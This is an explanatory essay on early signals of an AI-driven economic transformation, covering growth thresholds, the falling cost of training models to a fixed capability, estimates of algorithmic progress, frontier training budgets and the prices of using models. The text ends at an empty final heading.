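# Early signals of an AI-driven economic transformation: training costs, research papers and multimodal training

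## What is being forecast, and what counts as an early signal

An AI-driven economic transformation is a lasting rise in economic growth, caused by artificial intelligence, to a rate far above its historical range. If one comes, growth statistics will show it only once it is under way, and governments and firms would like earlier notice. Some forecasters therefore track measures that might change sooner. Three they often name are the falling cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance, the growing number of AI research papers, and the spread of training on images, sound, video and robot actions as well as text.

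An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the model's errors. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once and for inference every time someone uses the model, so the two costs can change quite differently. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

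The basic economic measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, and gross world product is the equivalent for the whole world. Economists use total factor productivity to account for growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, with electricity as the standard example.

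### Which event?

A forecaster has to pick an event before looking for its signals, and the literature offers several that do not coincide.

One is the "economic singularity", a term the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) uses in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* for a boundary in the progress of computing and AI beyond which growth speeds up sharply, as improvements spread through the economy faster and faster. He dates the singularity to when economic growth crosses 20% a year. His data are American, so in practice he was looking for a singularity in the US economy.

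Researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, set their thresholds on world output instead. Ajeya Cotra defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives gross world product to grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, studied "explosive growth", which he defines as growth above 30% a year. Doubling times make such rates easier to picture. If g is the yearly growth rate, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

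| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

World output now grows at about 3% a year. If it grew at 30% a year, it would be about 23 times as large after twelve years.

The historical record offers evidence both for and against such a number. Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Over ten thousand years, though, world growth has accelerated. Davidson notes that it took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. On one simple curve that fits the long series well, world output becomes infinite by 2047, which is a reason to distrust the curve, though perhaps not to dismiss the acceleration. Davidson gives weight to both records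 but trusts the steady one more for the near future, because its data are more recent and better. The economists in the main survey he found were far more conservative. On average they expected growth of 2.1% a year per person to 2100, and every one of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. However, nobody had asked them about advanced AI or shown them the long series.

A looser definition specifies no growth rate and instead compares the transformation with the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, proposed it in 2016. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses a version of it, describing a transformation "at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution" but over a vastly shorter time. A 2026 statement by economists raises the possibility of a change larger than the Industrial Revolution (Forbes,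 2026).

This wording can come true even if growth never reaches any of the thresholds above. Living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, according to Anton Korinek's summary of his research in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. A twentyfold rise over forty years would require per-person growth of about 8% a year. Most people would call that a second industrial revolution, but it would not meet the thresholds of Nordhaus, Cotra or Davidson.

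The gap matters because some serious estimates fall inside it. The research organisation RAND simulated an "Agent World", in which AI works autonomously and can replace human workers completely, and a "Tool World", in which AI only assists them. Growth was on average 3.8 percentage points a year higher in the Agent World, and RAND presents its results as an upper bound. Added to growth of 3%, that makes roughly 7%, enough to double the economy about every ten years. Forecasters may use "transformation" to mean either the replacement of workers or 30% growth, which have very different odds. Other writers define it without reference to growth. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* describes a definition under which AI would hold most of the world's full-time jobs or earn over half of its wages.

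Growth thresholds also depend on how well GDP measures the economy. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's work, Korinek asked "growth in what?", since economists designed GDP around human purposes and it may poorly fit an economy of machines that produce for other machines. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on what GDP already misses, such as free digital goods and better quality in personalised services. A transformation could therefore run for some time before it showed up in official figures.

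Still, a growth threshold lets two people who disagree establish later who was right. A usable forecast specifies a territory, a rate, a duration and a deadline. One example is that world output will grow by more than 20% a year for three consecutive years before 2045. The duration rules out a rebound from a deep recession. The territory matters because a small country can double its output quickly by opening an oil field. A forecaster who thinks 8% growth would already be transformative should forecast that as a separate event with its own probability.

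### What makes a signal useful

Economists who study business cycles classify indicators by when they change relative to an event such as a recession. A leading indicator changes before the event, as permits for new houses tend to fall before a recession. A coincident indicator, such as industrial production, changes at the same time as the event, and a lagging indicator, such as the average length of unemployment, changes afterwards. The lead time is the interval between a signal and the event that follows it. A signal is a false alarm if no event follows within the stated period.

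If a forecaster defines the transformation by output growth, then output growth is a coincident indicator, which changes only as the transformation happens. In practice the data arrive even later, because statistical offices publish GDP weeks after a quarter ends and revise it for years. Forecasters are therefore interested in measures of earlier activity in laboratories and data centres. To count as an early signal, such a measure should also pass four tests.

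An early signal must be measured consistently. If the definition of an "AI paper" widens every year, the count rises even if the amount of research doesn't. Similarly, estimates of training costs aren't comparable if one includes salaries and failed experiments and the next includes only computer time.

An early signal has to move early enough for the decision at hand. A lead time of six months may suit an investor, but it is of little use to a government planning schools or pensions. Delays in collecting and publishing the data also shorten the lead time.

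The reading should also look different if no transformation were coming. Nordhaus applied this test to productivity. Faster productivity growth is the central prediction of his accelerating model, but he rated it a weak "differential diagnosis", a medical term for telling apart illnesses that share symptoms, because productivity can speed up for other reasons. The likelihood ratio measures this difference as how many times more probable the reading is if the event is coming than if it is not. A reading that appears nine times in ten either way has a ratio of one, so it should not change anyone's forecast, even if the trend is steep.

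Finally, a good signal is hard to inflate. Once promotions, grants or share prices depend on a number, people find ways to raise it without changing what it was meant to measure.

The second and third tests conflict because the earlier a series moves, the more steps lie between it and growth, and the more ways it can rise without growth changing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab built its tracker from twelve direct measures of the economy rather than "more leading, speculative indicators". Anyone who uses the three trends instead accepts more false alarms to get an earlier warning.

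### Why anyone would watch these three trends

The search for such indicators has been a small research field since at least 2020, when *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) set out an agenda for it. The paper used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of everyone's answers and then score the results. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 did the scoring. The question of which indicators are most useful (examples were compute, talent, investment, economic impact and benchmark performance) scored 4.10 out of 5 for importance. How best to validate forecasts of AI progress scored 4.62, the highest of any question. Only eight people scored each of these two questions, so the gap means little by itself, but the ranking seems right. As the paper notes, extending a trend is less difficult than finding a series that has enough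 data and also signals something that matters.

Economists have since drawn up longer lists of indicators. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal grouped candidate indicators ranging from the inputs to AI to productivity, financial markets and the distribution of income. They expect that no single value in any one series will mark the boundary, and would read the indicators together. Their list includes indicators similar to two of the three trends, but none similar to the third, variety of training data.

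The **cost of training** a model to a fixed test score falls as hardware delivers more operations per dollar and as better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed. Korinek's summary for NBER cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that pace, a result that took 100 units of compute one year takes 40 the next. Lower costs should let more firms, universities and governments build models of a given quality or adapt them to their own work, which would multiply the uses of AI. They should also let the richest developers do more with their budgets. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* argues that new ideas reduce the compute required for artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a human can), while better hardware and more spending increase the compute used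 in the largest training run. In this framework, someone can build artificial general intelligence once the largest run reaches the required compute. If economic growth follows from that, training costs will have fallen before the growth begins.

The last step is the weakest. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, yet American productivity growth did not accelerate. He argues that the economy also depends on labour, energy and materials, so cheaper computing raises growth dramatically only if it can replace them. Seven decades of falling prices without a transformation are a reason for caution about the third test.

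**AI papers.** Research comes before products, and products come before any effect on economic output, so a surge in research should show up early. Papers are public and easy to track, with records that go back decades. More papers suggest that more people and money are going into AI, which should produce more ideas and then faster software progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted more work on scientometrics, the statistical study of scientific publications, as a source of indicators for AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would measure research effort more directly, by the number of people working on advanced AI and robotics or by their total pay. Where those figures are available, they are a better measure, because a count of papers misses whatever companies keep secret and rises when authors split one result into several papers.

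Even if research effort were counted perfectly, an increase in it would not guarantee faster growth. Davidson points out that the number of researchers grew exponentially over eighty years while income per person in the leading economies grew at only a constant rate, which economists explain by ideas getting harder to find. Research effort may therefore have to keep rising just to hold growth steady.

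**Multimodal training.** A model trained only on text can do work whose inputs and outputs are text. Much paid work also requires seeing, hearing or handling things, as when a nurse watches a patient, a mechanic listens to an engine or a warehouse worker picks up a box. Training one model on several kinds of data, such as pictures, sound, video and recorded robot movements, should widen the range of tasks it can do, and therefore the share of the economy that AI can reach. This breadth distinguishes a general-purpose technology from a tool for one trade.

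The emphasis on breadth has some theoretical support. Agrawal and colleagues summarise a chapter by Benjamin Jones, who models research as a chain of tasks in which the slow ones hold back the rest. He finds that covering many tasks matters more than excelling at a few. A turn towards training on video and robot actions would then suggest that developers were working on the tasks that hold growth back. It would not show that they had succeeded, since a developer can add video to the training data without making the model better at physical work. For robotics, Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose indicators of capability: dexterity, mobility and the share of human physical tasks that the machines complete.

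## Measuring the fall in the cost of training a given capability

Fixed-capability training cost is the money a developer would need, at a given date, to train a model that reaches a stated test score. The score stays the same from year to year, so the measure tracks the cost of matching an earlier result. This cost can fall quickly even while the budgets of frontier models rise, and it is separate from the price of using a trained model.

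### The arithmetic

Two things determine the cost:

cost in dollars = operations needed to reach the score ÷ operations bought per dollar

Software progress is the factor by which the number of operations needed to train a given capability falls each year, and hardware price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys. Multiplying software progress by the yearly improvement in price-performance gives the factor by which the cost falls each year. If the operations needed fall threefold in a year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as many, the cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 million to train today would cost about $256,000 in a year and $66,000 in two.

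In the second half of the formula, the computation a dollar buys depends on the share of a chip's peak speed that the training program achieves. Programs never quite reach the peak, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. Better code can raise that share, which makes training cheaper without reducing the number of operations. Only some estimates of software progress include this gain.

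### GPT-2 in 2019 and 2026

The best-documented case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, runs nanochat, an open project whose contributors try to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must beat GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests.

According to Karpathy's figures, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the original run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 an hour per chip. Karpathy's own run took 3.04 hours. An H100 costs about $3 an hour, according to nanochat.

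| Run | Chips | Hours | Price per chip-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 | 168 | $8 | about $43,000 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 8 | 3.04 | $3 | about $73 |

The training cost fell about 590-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 each year. The chip-hours required fell from 5,376 to about 24, a factor of 221, and the price of a chip-hour fell by a factor of 2.7.

Part of the factor of 221 comes from faster hardware. By their makers' specifications, an H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second and a TPU v3 about 123 trillion, a ratio of eight. The remaining factor of about 27 comes from needing fewer operations and using more of each chip's peak speed.

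However, the "32 chips" were most likely 32 boards of four TPU v3 chips each, or 128 chips, because Google's list price of $8 an hour was for a whole board. The $43,000 total stays the same, but the split changes a great deal.

| Part of the 590-fold fall | If OpenAI used 32 single chips | If OpenAI used 32 four-chip boards |
|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware, by peak speed | 8 | 2 |
| Cheaper hours | 2.7 | 2.7 |
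| Fewer operations and busier chips | 27 | 110 |
| Hardware price-performance, per year | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| Everything else, per year | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach have separately re-estimated the progress since GPT-2. Both find that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Over seven years, that is 27 to 41 times fewer operations. If the original hardware was 32 boards, fuller use of the chips would have to account for the remaining factor of three or four. That is plausible, since Karpathy's run performed 4.33 × 10^19 operations, about half of what eight H100s could do at peak in that time, and training programs in 2019 were much less efficient.

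Contributors have since beaten the January time. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists runs of 2.91 hours on 2 February 2026, 2.76 on 5 February, 2.02 in early March and 1.80 on 9 March. At $24 an hour for the machine, the 1.80-hour run costs about $43, a thousandth of the 2019 figure. RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026) adds a 1.65-hour run on 14 March, but this summary was generated automatically and is less reliable than the project's own file.

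These records also cover too short a period to extrapolate from reliably. Training time fell by a factor of 1.7 in 39 days. At that pace it would fall about 135-fold in a year, which is unrealistic. The CORE score is also noisy. When Karpathy repeated the 2.02-hour run seven times with identical settings, scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. The average was just above the threshold, but three of the seven runs fell below it.

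A related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, shows a much higher rate of improvement on fixed hardware. Its contributors train a model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to a set error level on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or about 6.5-fold per year. But the starting program was out of date, and most of the speedup came from catching up with what other researchers already knew. METR sorted the 77 records by where each idea came from and found that techniques taken directly from existing papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest made it only 1.6 times faster.

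Results from both contests are also biased because contributors know the exact score they have to reach and can tune their programs for it as often as they like, while the recorded cost covers only the successful run. OpenAI had no such target in 2019, though the $43,000 figure also excludes its failed experiments.

### Estimating software progress from many models

GPT-2 is a single model, and small by present standards. To find a rate for the whole field, researchers collect the training compute, release dates and scores of many models. They then estimate software progress in one of two ways.

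A researcher can measure software progress by picking a capability level and finding the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The researcher then plots their training compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a line to the points. The line slopes downward, and its slope is the rate of software progress.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, applied this to models from 2023 to 2025. His analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index of test scores to calculate a separate rate of decline for each capability level. When Scher weighted the levels by his own judgement and averaged them, the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, or halved every two months. The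 median rate was 16-fold a year, so the choice of average alone changes the result by a factor of almost four. Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The lines are unreliable because each runs through only a handful of models. Anson Ho, writing in a personal capacity in Epoch AI's newsletter, gives an extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that were a monthly trend, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

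**Fitting a statistical model.** This approach uses all the data at once but has to assume a relationship between compute, capability and time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the amount of capability that extra compute adds and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To isolate k, they compared models of different sizes within one family, which a developer had trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model. Among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a constant capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), about six, each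 year.

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in k have large effects on the estimated fall in cost. The estimate is about fivefold a year using the original Llama family, fourfold using Llama 2, and twentyfold using Llama 3.1, where k is lower. The confidence intervals for the three run from 1 to 50, and nobody has explained why Llama 3.1 is so different.

Whitfill objects that Ho's 2024 study of language models, the usual source for the claim that software progress is about threefold a year, treated software quality as the same at every laboratory on any given date, although some laboratories have better methods than others. If those with the best methods also tend to have the most compute, the fit attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute and underestimates software progress. If laboratories with weak methods make up for them with more compute, the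 fit overestimates it. Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than he estimated, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would turn a tripling each year into annual growth of 13%.

| Estimate | Approach | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill's and Gundlach's estimates for GPT-2, reported by METR | One small model, 2019–2026 | 1.6–1.7 |
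| Ho's 2024 study | Statistical model | 3 (interval 1.5–64) |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model | 6 (interval 1–50) |
| MIRI, median | Fitted lines | 16 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Fitted lines | 60 |

Part of the spread is noise, but the studies also measure different things. Ho's 2024 study covers 2012 to 2023 and measures only pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from bulk text. Scher's study covers newer models, whose scores also reflect post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Few developers publish how much compute they use for post-training, so these gains can seem to take less compute than they do. Developers may also train models for the tests themselves, which would raise scores faster than useful ability.

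Ho's best guess in 2026 was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He added that his answer might change from day to day. The interval is too wide to be much use for forecasting. If a training run costs $100 million today and hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same capability in two years would cost about $15 million at the bottom of Ho's interval, $590,000 at his best guess and $24,000 at the top.

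### When the gain depends on the size of the run

At a rate of tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, should have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs are too similar for better algorithms alone to explain a gain that large.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) tried to find the gains by experiment. They started from the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 reported in Ho's 2024 study. They defined the gain from a new method as f if it needs only C/f operations to match what the old method achieves with C. Earlier studies had mostly treated f as a constant, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C, so a method could bring a larger gain in a large training run than in a small one.

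The team began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They used a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Transformers are the type of neural network behind almost all language models since 2017. For each part, the team measured how much compute different versions needed to reach the same error.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
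| Moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in range | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67 |
| A newer way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (the formula that shapes each unit's output) | 1.17 |
| A newer form of the step that keeps internal values in range | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for the size of adjustments | under 1.05 |

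The combined gains were smaller than the product of the individual estimates. With the switch from the older type of network included, the estimates predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. For four changes made to Transformers after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. A likely reason is that the parts of a modern network suit one another, so putting an old part into it does more damage than the same part did in the network of its day. An ablation therefore makes each improvement look bigger than it was, and combining published efficiency gains to estimate software progress will probably give too high a number.

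Other studies estimate the gains from three more improvements: better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and networks that use only some of their parts for each piece. Including these estimates raises the total to about 76, which leaves a gap of roughly 290-fold.

The team then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network, which reads a text one piece at a time. They trained both at many sizes and fitted the curve

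error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can remove and C is training compute. A larger α means that the error falls faster as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With those exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), about 2.4. The team saw this within their own experiments. At a loose error target the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and at a stricter target 29 times as much. A Transformer with the older parts had an α of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the improvements since 2017 were worth about the same at every size.

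Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for training runs in 2023. At that size, replacing the LSTM with a Transformer gives a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data gives another 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted gives 2.6-fold. These multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold over eleven years, or 2.1 times a year. A 22,000-fold gain over the same period would be 2.5 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain comes from the first two changes, whose effects depend on the size of the training run.

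The extrapolation is the weak part of the argument. As Ho pointed out, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the team had to extend the LSTM curve across five powers of ten, which greatly magnifies small errors in its slope. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% and kept the curve fixed at 10^16 operations, the totals ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept a different constant fixed, the range was 17 to 2.16 million. Few researchers have tried to make LSTMs scale well, so better settings might also narrow the gap. However, the claim that most of the gain comes from changes that depend on size held throughout the team's checks. The slow progress at GPT-2's size fits that claim, although it could also have other causes.

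### What a measured fall would then mean

If researchers had no new ideas for several years and developers simply built larger Transformers, a study that compared each year's models with an LSTM would still find rising efficiency, because the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues work through such a case with a series of ever larger Transformers, all of a type that uses only some of its parts at a time. It is equally correct to say that the efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and that it doesn't rise at all relative to ordinary Transformers, where it stays at a constant factor of two.

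Forecasters could therefore mistake a rise in spending for a stream of inventions. If they treat fast software progress and growing frontier budgets as separate signs of a coming transformation, they may be counting much of the same thing twice. Measured progress would also slow if budgets stopped growing, whether because of regulation or a shortage of chips or electricity. A series that tracks a single fixed score is less prone to this problem, because the score roughly determines the size of the training run. The problem is worst in estimates that combine models of very different sizes.

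The dependence of these gains on size also weakens one reason to watch training costs, which is that falling costs would let many more organisations train their own models. The largest gains went to developers who could already afford the largest runs. For a small run of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and his co-authors suggest that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips.

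### Better data and distillation

Ho thinks better data explains most of the software progress that algorithms do not explain. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter the pages heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add text written by other models to teach the skills they want. In the nanochat records, changing the training data cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.76 hours to 2.02, the largest single improvement on the leaderboard. Karpathy had already tried three other datasets, and each made the results worse, so good data is hard to recognise in advance. Data also fits better than size with Ho's account that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

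The evidence on data's contribution is mixed. One large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite claims a tenfold gain for its own new dataset, yet most of the older web datasets it tested were within a factor of three of one another. Gundlach and colleagues ran no data experiments of their own.

Distillation complicates the cost series more seriously. A developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, which is far cheaper than training it to learn the same skills from scratch. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's ability and took about 3% of the compute. A cost series that includes it would show a drop of more than thirtyfold, but the usual accounts leave out the cost of training BERT first. Distillation lowers the cost of copying an existing capability, but not the cost of reaching a new one. Ho and colleagues removed models they knew to be distilled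 and still found a sixfold fall each year, so distillation cannot explain the whole decline. However, developers do not always disclose distillation, so some distilled models may remain in the data.

The formula at the start of this section counts only computing, but data costs money too. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and the practice environments in which models learn. If a developer pays specialists to write better examples and then needs half the compute, a series based on compute shows the cost halving, even if the total bill has gone up.

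### Keeping a series that other people can check

A useful record needs a public test that developers don't train for and a threshold that stays fixed. The result should be the average of several runs, since a single run can pass by luck. The record should list the number of operations, the share of the hardware's peak speed achieved and the hourly price separately, because falling rental prices and better algorithms have different causes and may not continue together. The starting and ending prices must also be of the same kind. nanochat's two-hour run costs about $48 at ordinary rates but only about $15 on spare capacity that the provider can withdraw at any moment, so comparing that $15 with a 2019 list price would exaggerate the fall threefold.

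Tracking more than one score also helps. GPT-2's level is cheap enough for anyone to test, but it is so far below current models that we may learn little about them from its cost. A second series at the level of a more recent model would cost more and depend on rougher compute estimates. If the cost fell much faster at the higher level, that would support the view that gains depend on size, provided that neither series included distilled models.

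## Reading the rising cost of frontier models and the price of using them

The cost of training a model to a given capability falls every year, but the largest training runs keep getting more expensive because developers spend the savings, and more, on bigger runs.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software since a chosen starting date. If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 4 in a year, a dollar buys 4 times as much effective compute. A developer who wants 10 times as much effective compute then has to spend 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 times as much. If the original run cost $100 million, matching its capability a year later would cost $25 million, and a run with 10 times its effective compute would cost $250 million.

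| Year | Effective compute of the largest run | Cost of the largest run | Cost of matching the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | 10 | $250 million | $25 million |
| 2 | 100 | $625 million | $6.3 million |
| 3 | 1,000 | $1.56 billion | $1.6 million |

Developers accept rising costs because capability grows roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute again. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the pattern a Jevons paradox, in which computing gets cheaper but its use grows faster than its price falls, so total spending rises. The paradox is named after the economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

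The factor of 2.5 depends on how much compute developers choose to buy as well as on the technology. If better software made a given capability 13 times cheaper each year and developers still wanted 10 times more effective compute, their bill would fall by almost a quarter. Frontier budgets can therefore shrink while progress speeds up, and a forecaster who sees only the budgets can't tell whether this has happened or developers have lost confidence.

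In 2024, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch later estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost about $490 million. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used for their newest models, so for 2026 there are better figures for whole companies than for single training runs.

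### What a training figure leaves out

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a misread training cost. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training the model took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated in the technical report that this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and what DeepSeek had paid for its chips.

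A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many commentators took $5.6 million to be the price of catching up with OpenAI. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. The $5.6 million figure was impressively low even when read correctly. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months before V3. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $62 million, eleven times the V3 figure.

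When a developer doesn't publish how many chip-hours a training run used, outsiders have to estimate them from the number of operations and the share of the chips' peak speed that the run probably achieved. Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for pre-training. For a run of 10^26 operations on chips like DeepSeek's at $2 an hour, that range alone puts the cost between $160 million and $375 million. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards good answers, achieves only 5–20% of peak speed, so estimates for models that rely heavily on it are even less certain.

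Epoch AI also finds that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute. Most of the rest pays for experiments, including failed runs. From press reports, Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for training and research and about $2.7 billion on inference. The remaining $2.9 billion or so covered everything else, including staff.

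### Developers' budgets and capital spending

Anthropic's spending has since grown far beyond those amounts. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You (2026) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year.

Not all of that growth reflects more computing, because scarcity can also raise spending. About $5 billion of Anthropic's quarterly bill was for short-term capacity, which cost much more than the same capacity under long contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's filing.

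Only about a quarter of Anthropic's capacity serves paying customers, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), a Swedish article that cites the Financial Times. If costs divide the same way, research and training account for about $30 billion of costs running at $40 billion a year. The final training run of any one model would account for a fraction of that $30 billion.

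Large technology companies spend far more still on data centres, which they use themselves or rent to others. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up capital spending, the money put into long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year.

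Even the companies' own accounts don't yield a single growth rate. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle and reports $230.4 billion, up 118% from $105.8 billion. But Fitzgerald's numbers imply about $114 billion a year earlier for four firms, more than PYMNTS reports for five. PYMNTS counts only spending on property and equipment, while Fitzgerald's total probably includes leased equipment, so a growth rate calculated by combining the two series would be meaningless.

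| What the figure covers | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| One successful training run | DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | $5.6 million |
| A year of training and research compute | Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion |
| All computing and infrastructure for one quarter | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion |
| Capital spending by four technology firms for one quarter | Third quarter of 2026 | over $210 billion |

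Capital spending is a poor proxy for training budgets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Capital spending is useful as an early signal, though, because the money is spent before the computing happens. A one-gigawatt data centre needs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

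### Three prices for the same model

Developers sell access to their models by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one, and quote prices per million tokens. The final bill depends on the number of tokens used as well as the **price per token**.

The **price for a given benchmark score** is the cost of running the whole benchmark on a model that reaches that score, so it depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token than an older model and still cost more to run, because it writes out long intermediate steps before it answers.

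The **price per completed task** also takes account of failure:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each completed task costs 40 cents on average. A new model charges $5 per million tokens, uses 200,000 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so each completed task costs $1.25. The cost per completed task has roughly tripled even though the token price has halved. This calculation assumes that the user can recognise a failed attempt at no cost. If a person has to check the work, their wages add to the cost and may well exceed the price of the tokens.

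The price per token can also rise while the total cost of a task falls. Epoch AI compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million on a low reasoning setting. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost roughly three times as much as before.

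### The price of a given score

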